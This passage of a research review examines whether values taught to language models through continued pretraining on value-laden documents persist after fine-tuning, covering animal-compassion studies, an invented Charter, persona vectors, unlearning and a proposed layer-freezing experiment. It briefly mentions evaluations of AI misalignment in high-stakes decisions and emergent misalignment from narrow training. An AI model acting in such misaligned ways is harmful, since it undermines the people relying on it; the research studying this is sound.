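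Both models may still have been somewhat more compassionate than they would have been without any value training, since a control model in a separate experiment, trained on documents about urban density, scored 44.8%. It is hard to tell how much of their compassion remained, though, because both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 samples, although the new training had nothing to do with animals. General practice at answering instructions probably raised them.

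The initial gap also calls for caution because the documents provided 5.12 million training tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the answers. In addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the responses. In another of the paper's experiments, training on its documents led to higher scores than training on documents by two other models. This could be because it writes better documents, or because it gives higher grades to responses that discuss animals the way it does.

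Brazilek and Tidmarsh think their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added the documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own data doesn't fully support this, because in another experiment they started from the base version of Llama and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores. The amount of training seems at least as likely an explanation. They trained on a few million tokens with LoRA, while Tice and colleagues trained on 500 million and updated every weight. Under the compression argument, values learned from less training should also fade faster.

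### Situations the documents don't show

A developer can't demonstrate every situation in advance, so a value is useful only if the model also applies it in situations the examples didn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven Charter clauses that can decide which crew to choose. All seven appeared in midtraining, but only five affected the choices in the example assignments that followed. In this experiment, those examples all showed the Charter's choice. The models learned the five clauses almost perfectly, with or without Charter documents. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM's rate of Charter choices from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's from 26% to 37%.

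Much of the benefit came from worked examples inside the documents. About half the Charter documents went through an assignment step by step, and the others only described how clerks think. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the two kinds together raised the rate of Charter choices after ambiguous examples from 22% to 65%, while descriptions alone raised it only to 37%. A worked example is close to a fine-tuning example in another format, so part of what looks like generalisation from a described value may be ordinary learning from demonstrations.

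The researchers found something similar with Python 4, a fictional programming language. They midtrained models on documents about eight of its rules, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of those rules. The models became less likely to follow the other four rules, even though the programs never contradicted them. This looks more like forgetting than a change of motive.

Tice and colleagues also had little success when they replaced their documents about high-stakes decisions with fiction featuring a kind and reliable AI, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories lowered the misalignment rate much less than the targeted documents did. The stories are longer and contain a lot of plot and scenery, so they may have worked less well because little of their text is about AI behaviour, not only because they differ from the test.

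The animal study gives the most encouraging result for generalisation. Its documents never mentioned people, yet the trained model showed more compassion towards humans than a control model trained on documents about urban density, and a significant difference remained after unrelated fine-tuning. However, the test had only 15 questions, and the study made many comparisons without correcting for the added risk of false positives. If the result holds up, the model learned something broader than a habit of mentioning animals.

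Minder and colleagues tested whether knowledge from pretraining could reach the finished assistant without being reinforced in post-training. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections cited the missing article at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model without reflections never cited it. Citing an article shows that the model can identify when the article applies, but not that its decisions follow it. Its choices in the untargeted dilemmas are better evidence of how it acts, though it made them by picking one of two options.

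None of the four studies reports in its main text how much each layer changed, and neither do the additional evaluations of Tice and colleagues or the further experiments on the Charter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite Hong and colleagues (2024) for the idea that fine-tuning mainly alters later layers and leaves more basic representations alone, but they don't test it on their own models. Tice and colleagues have released their matched models, so other researchers could measure where the documents changed the network and compare that with what survived post-training.

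## What the layer pattern can tell us about values

The evidence on layers and the evidence on values come mostly from separate studies, so any conclusion about how deeply a model absorbs values needs an argument that connects the two.

There are three possible readings of what continued pretraining changes in a model. The shallow reading is that it changes the model's wording but not its concepts. The deep reading is that value-laden text changes the concepts too. The selection reading is that the model already represents many characters and values, and training changes which of them it acts on.

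### The shallow reading

The shallow reading depends on three assumptions: continued pretraining mostly changes the early and late layers, those layers process words while the middle layers process concepts, and values depend on concepts. If all three are true, a model trained on documents about honest AIs will learn to sound like them without becoming more honest.

The evidence that the early and late layers change comes mainly from training on new languages. The token tables have much less to learn from English documents about values, so with these documents it is plausible to assume change only in the late layers, where Billa found the largest changes after training on familiar English. The evidence that the middle layers stay the same is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe a preserved semantic hub, but Ahuja and Blevins found changes in Gemma's middle layers that harmed comprehension.

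The weakest assumption is that late layers affect only wording. Suppose a model must choose between crew A, which the rules favour, and crew B, which is cheaper. It gives them scores of 2 and 1, so it chooses A with a probability of 73%. If training changes only the last layer and raises B's score by 2, the probability of A falls to 27%. The information about the rules and prices in the earlier layers is unchanged, but the model is now more likely to choose B.

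To favour the cheaper crew in every case, and not just crew B, the last layer would need information about which crew is cheaper. Earlier layers may already have computed this and written it to the residual stream, so a change confined to the last layer can still affect decisions in many situations.

### What Hong and colleagues measured

Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite one paper for the claims that fine-tuning mainly alters later layers and that behaviour learned in further pretraining generalises more reliably than behaviour learned in fine-tuning. That paper partly supports the first claim but doesn't test the second.

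In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning, which means training a model to stop showing knowledge of something. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games. They then put parts of the original model back to see which ones restored the lost answers.

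They split the output of each MLP into two factors:

MLP output = m · W_out

The coefficients m determine how strongly the model draws on each row of W_out, the MLP's presumed store of facts. The paper calls these rows "value vectors", a term that has nothing to do with moral values. The recovery score was

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring),

where the error is the squared difference from the original model's token scores. A score of 1 means that the original answers came back completely, and 0 means that restoring the part didn't help.

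Restoring the old W_out gave scores below 0.001 at every depth, while restoring the old coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring attention outputs while holding the other parts fixed gave scores that reached only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo. The researchers conclude that the training left the stored knowledge in place and changed how the models retrieved it.

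This doesn't show that the weights of the last layers changed most. Coefficients are activations, so they include changes passed up from lower layers, which a measure of each layer's own change would exclude. The restored coefficients also came from the original model answering the same question, so they already reflected its answer. Restoring them just before the output should recover a good part of that answer, whatever the training had changed.

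The study also makes Brazilek and Tidmarsh's contrast less clear. Its training data were 6,000 passages per concept from pretraining corpora, and one of its two methods raises the model's loss on such text, which is close to next-token training in reverse. The study includes no ordinary further pretraining for comparison.

As with the Charter, the models' behaviour changed a great deal while their knowledge seems to have stayed the same. But the effects went well beyond wording. As the models' answers about the target concept moved away from the originals, so did their answers about unrelated subjects. These results fit the selection reading at least as well as the shallow one.

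### The deep reading

The deep reading starts from a similar picture of the network but leads to the opposite conclusion. Text in a language the model already knows contains no new vocabulary, so training on it should change the first and last layers little. What the model learns must therefore be conceptual, and if the middle layers handle concepts, the change must occur there.

The word "must" is too strong, because the late layers can learn more than vocabulary. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" in their documents. The documents scored 0.21 for diversity of neighbouring word pairs, compared with 0.39 for the questions and answers, although the documents' greater total length probably explains part of the gap. A model can lower its loss on such text by learning to predict the stock phrases, and much of that learning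 could happen in the late layers.

The loss also gives no special weight to the passages that express the value. Their documents could be up to 2,500 tokens long. If 50 tokens in a document of that length depend on whether the writer cares about animals, the other 98% of the terms in the loss concern format, grammar and subject matter. Most of the measured change in any layer could then come from learning the genre.

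Experiments on other English text only partially support the deep reading. In the OLMo models of Borodin and colleagues, MLPs changed more in later layers whatever the training text, so the largest changes weren't in the middle even when the language was familiar. But Harada and colleagues found that changes around 60% of the way through the network were associated with the largest gains, even though later layers changed more. If values behave like the skills in that study, the changes that matter could be in the middle without being the largest.

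The most direct evidence on values by layer comes from persona vectors, a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers collect responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, then subtract the average activations for the opposing responses from the average for the supporting ones. The result is a direction in the residual stream at a given layer, and adding it while the model is writing should steer the model towards the value.

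In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. They chose the layer where adding the vectors steered the model best, which was layer 18 in Qwen-3-8B and layer 16 in Olmo-3-7B, about halfway through each network.

This is weaker support for the deep reading than it seems, because the best layer for steering isn't necessarily the layer that training changes. By the middle of the network, the model has already represented what the text is about, and enough layers remain to act on an added vector. That would make the middle a good place to intervene even if training on documents mostly changed other layers. The researchers also tried only every second layer from layer 10 upwards, so they skipped most of the first third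 of the network.

The relations between values also looked much the same at different depths. Liu and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of values was at each layer they examined. Except at the final layer of the Qwen models, these similarities had an average rank correlation above 0.9 with those at the chosen layer. A distinction made early can remain readable in the residual stream many layers later, so finding a value direction at layer 18 doesn't show that the value is located there.

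### The selection reading

Pretraining data includes text by and about kind people, cruel people, officials, villains and helpful machines. On the selection reading, a pretrained model can already predict what each would do, and training on value-laden documents mainly changes which character it adopts.

A simple formula shows why this could take very little change. Suppose the model behaves like a mixture of two characters, one that follows the rules 90% of the time and another that follows them 10% of the time:

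P(follows the rules) = w · 0.9 + (1 − w) · 0.1

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 increases how often the model follows the rules from 26% to 74%, without changing either character.

The shift in w is a change of about 2.8 in log-odds. If the model computed those log-odds from an activation vector of length 100, changing a single row of weights by 0.028 in the right direction would produce that shift. Real models probably don't store the choice in one row, but the example shows how a change too small to stand out in any layer profile could reverse a model's behaviour.

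The work on persona vectors offers some evidence that the values are there beforehand. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, using 5,000 example conversations or 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested each copy on situations where two values conflict and calculated how far training on one value had shifted the model's adherence to another. If adherence rises from a to a′, the score is

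(a′ − a) / (1 − a),

and if it falls, the denominator is a. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.2.

After Qwen-3-8B was trained on answer pairs, the value in the training data had an average score of 0.33, and the other values shifted up or down by an average of 0.18. Training on one value therefore also affected others, as narrow training does in emergent misalignment.

The researchers then asked whether they could have predicted these side effects from the models before the value training. The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. No symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained,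 but it is hard to see how the prediction could work at all if the models did not already represent these values.

Prompting provides another kind of evidence because it doesn't change a model's weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave models questions from the World Values Survey and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. A targeted prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, although one of the paper's tables lists power among the values that need training. A model that can express a value on request must already represent it in some form. But playing a role for one conversation differs from adopting the value by default, and we can't tell the two apart from survey answers.

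Brazilek and Tidmarsh came closer to testing selection through documents. They trained one model on documents about the benefits of animal welfare and another on similar documents that also claimed helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The second model was noticeably more compassionate, as one would expect if the documents work by attaching a value to the character the model later plays. But telling the model in its prompt that it was such an assistant produced only a small, statistically insignificant increase in compassion. On the selection reading, that prompt should have had a larger effect.

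Selection can't fully explain the effect of training on documents that contain something new. Baines and colleagues invented their Charter, so the models had to learn its clauses during midtraining before they could select it. Selection better explains the next stage, in which 164 conflicting examples changed the models' choices but left their knowledge of the Charter intact.

The selection reading also risks being unfalsifiable, because almost every layer profile is compatible with it if a small change in any layer can alter a model's values. It needs predictions that could fail. The most useful one is that training on one value should shift other values in the pattern we would expect from the base model's representations.

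### Position and resistance

We can't infer from a layer's position how easily the values in it can be overwritten, although the shallow and deep readings often come with the claim that values in the last layers are easy to overwrite and those in the middle layers persist. In any layer, a small weight change affects a value score only to the extent that it points along the score's gradient, as with the loss.

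Suppose a model learned a value entirely in layer 5. Later training moves layer 5 by 4 units at right angles to the gradient of the value's score, which has no effect on the value. It also moves layer 30 by 0.5 units directly against a gradient of length 0.6, which lowers the score by 0.3. The model loses much of the value even though the layer 5 weights still support it as before. Similarly, a value learned in the last layer can survive large later changes to that layer if they point in directions unrelated to the value.

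Hong and colleagues' unlearning experiments may be a real case of this. The knowledge seems to have stayed in the MLPs, but the models stopped using it.

The kind of later training matters too. In the experiment that linked compassion to AI, Brazilek and Tidmarsh further trained the same document-trained models in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning with scores from a reward model did not. The value started in the same place both times, so its starting layer can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning may have preserved compassion because it changed the weights less, but the paper doesn't measure this.

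Robustness can also vary between models that had the same kind of training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then tested whether each model kept to its values after a reply violating them was inserted into the conversation. Models whose six values had similar persona vectors tended to keep to them better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The test measured resistance to a misleading conversation, not to further training, but it is another case where something other than depth helps predict how well values hold.

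In the survey study, Zhang and colleagues rank ways of changing a value by the resources they require, from prompts to written reasoning, fine-tuning and finally pretraining. They reserve pretraining, meaning a full-scale phase rather than a short continuation, for values that are "pre-train locked". The tests behind this label measure only changes in survey answers, so they don't show whether such values lie deep in the network.

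The label also rests on little evidence, since it applies to only one of 20 combinations of model and value, tradition in Qwen2.5-7B. The tables compare prompts, reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning, but they include no pretraining run. Fine-tuning on examples shifted the tradition score by 0.227, which evidently fell short of the threshold. On a second dataset, a smaller shift of 0.215 was enough for another value to count as adjustable by prompt.

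On that dataset, the ranking correctly predicted the least resource-intensive effective method in 14 of the 20 cases. Choosing "prompt" every time would have been correct in 17. The study provides fairly good evidence that prompts can shift what models express, but very weak evidence that only pretraining can change some values.

### A proposed experiment

None of these studies changes only the value in the training text and then examines the layers. The design proposed below would do that, and its predictions are inferences from the three readings.

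The base model would be fully pretrained, with about 1 billion parameters and separate input and output tables, such as the smallest OLMo 2. Separate tables would let the researchers freeze one without freezing the other. The value should be one whose opposite a model could also plausibly hold, such as a preference for actions that can be undone.

Three sets of documents would supply the training text:

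- Value-laden documents describe people and AI systems that choose the reversible option and explain why.
- Value-reversed documents tell the same stories, but the characters choose the faster, irreversible option and defend that choice.
- Neutral documents have the same formats, lengths and settings, and the choices in them have nothing to do with reversibility.

For each set, the researchers would train all layers in one condition and freeze the early, middle or late third in the other three. They would freeze the input table along with the early third and the output head along with the late third. With two random seeds for each combination, this makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 runs. Every model would then go through the same post-training. Liu and colleagues' neutral instruction set would suit this step, since they removed every example that touched on any of their 66 values, leaving 19,748.

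Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 100 million tokens per run, half of them replay data, the total is

24 · 6 · 10⁹ · 10⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100, a common data-centre processor, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the 24 runs would take roughly ten hours on one H100. Post-training would add about a tenth to that if the examples average 500 tokens.

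To find the change that belongs to the value and not to the genre, the researchers would compare the value-laden and value-reversed models. For each layer,

r = ‖W(value, seed 1) − W(reversed, seed 2)‖ / ‖W(value, seed 1) − W(value, seed 2)‖.

As in the French medical experiment, a ratio near 1 for a layer means that any effect there is indistinguishable from seed noise. Since the models share a base, the researchers could also swap thirds of the layers between the value-laden and value-reversed models, without extra training, to see which third changes the choices.

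The main behavioural test would use situations that don't appear in the documents. A model this small may write poor explanations, so the test should compare the probabilities it gives to the reversible and irreversible options. With 1,000 situations, the sampling error on the difference between two models is about 2 percentage points. The "value effect" in the table is the gap between the value-laden and value-reversed models on this test.

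| Measurement | Shallow | Deep | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers where r is clearly above 1 | Late third, perhaps early third | Middle third | Possibly none |
| Value effect in new situations | Small, though the wording changes | Large | Large |
| Value effect with the middle third frozen | About the same | Mostly gone | Somewhat smaller |
| Value effect with the late third frozen | Mostly gone | Mostly kept | Somewhat smaller |
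| Shifts in other values | Few | Wherever values share concepts | As the base model's persona vectors predict |
| After identical post-training | Mostly gone | Mostly kept | Depends on which character post-training favours |

The prediction in the last row depends on the extra claim about position and resistance, so if it is wrong, that claim becomes doubtful before the reading does. For example, if the value effect depended on the late third of the layers and still survived post-training, that would be evidence against the link between late layers and fragile values, but the account of where the change falls could still be right.

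If the value effect survived whichever third of the layers the researchers froze, selection could explain it, but the unfrozen layers might instead have learned the value afresh. The layer swaps and the pattern of side effects would then matter more than the freezing runs. Two seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise, so a ratio of 1.1 in one layer would mean little. A 1-billion-parameter model may also represent characters and values less distinctly than a large one, in which case the experiment would underestimate selection.
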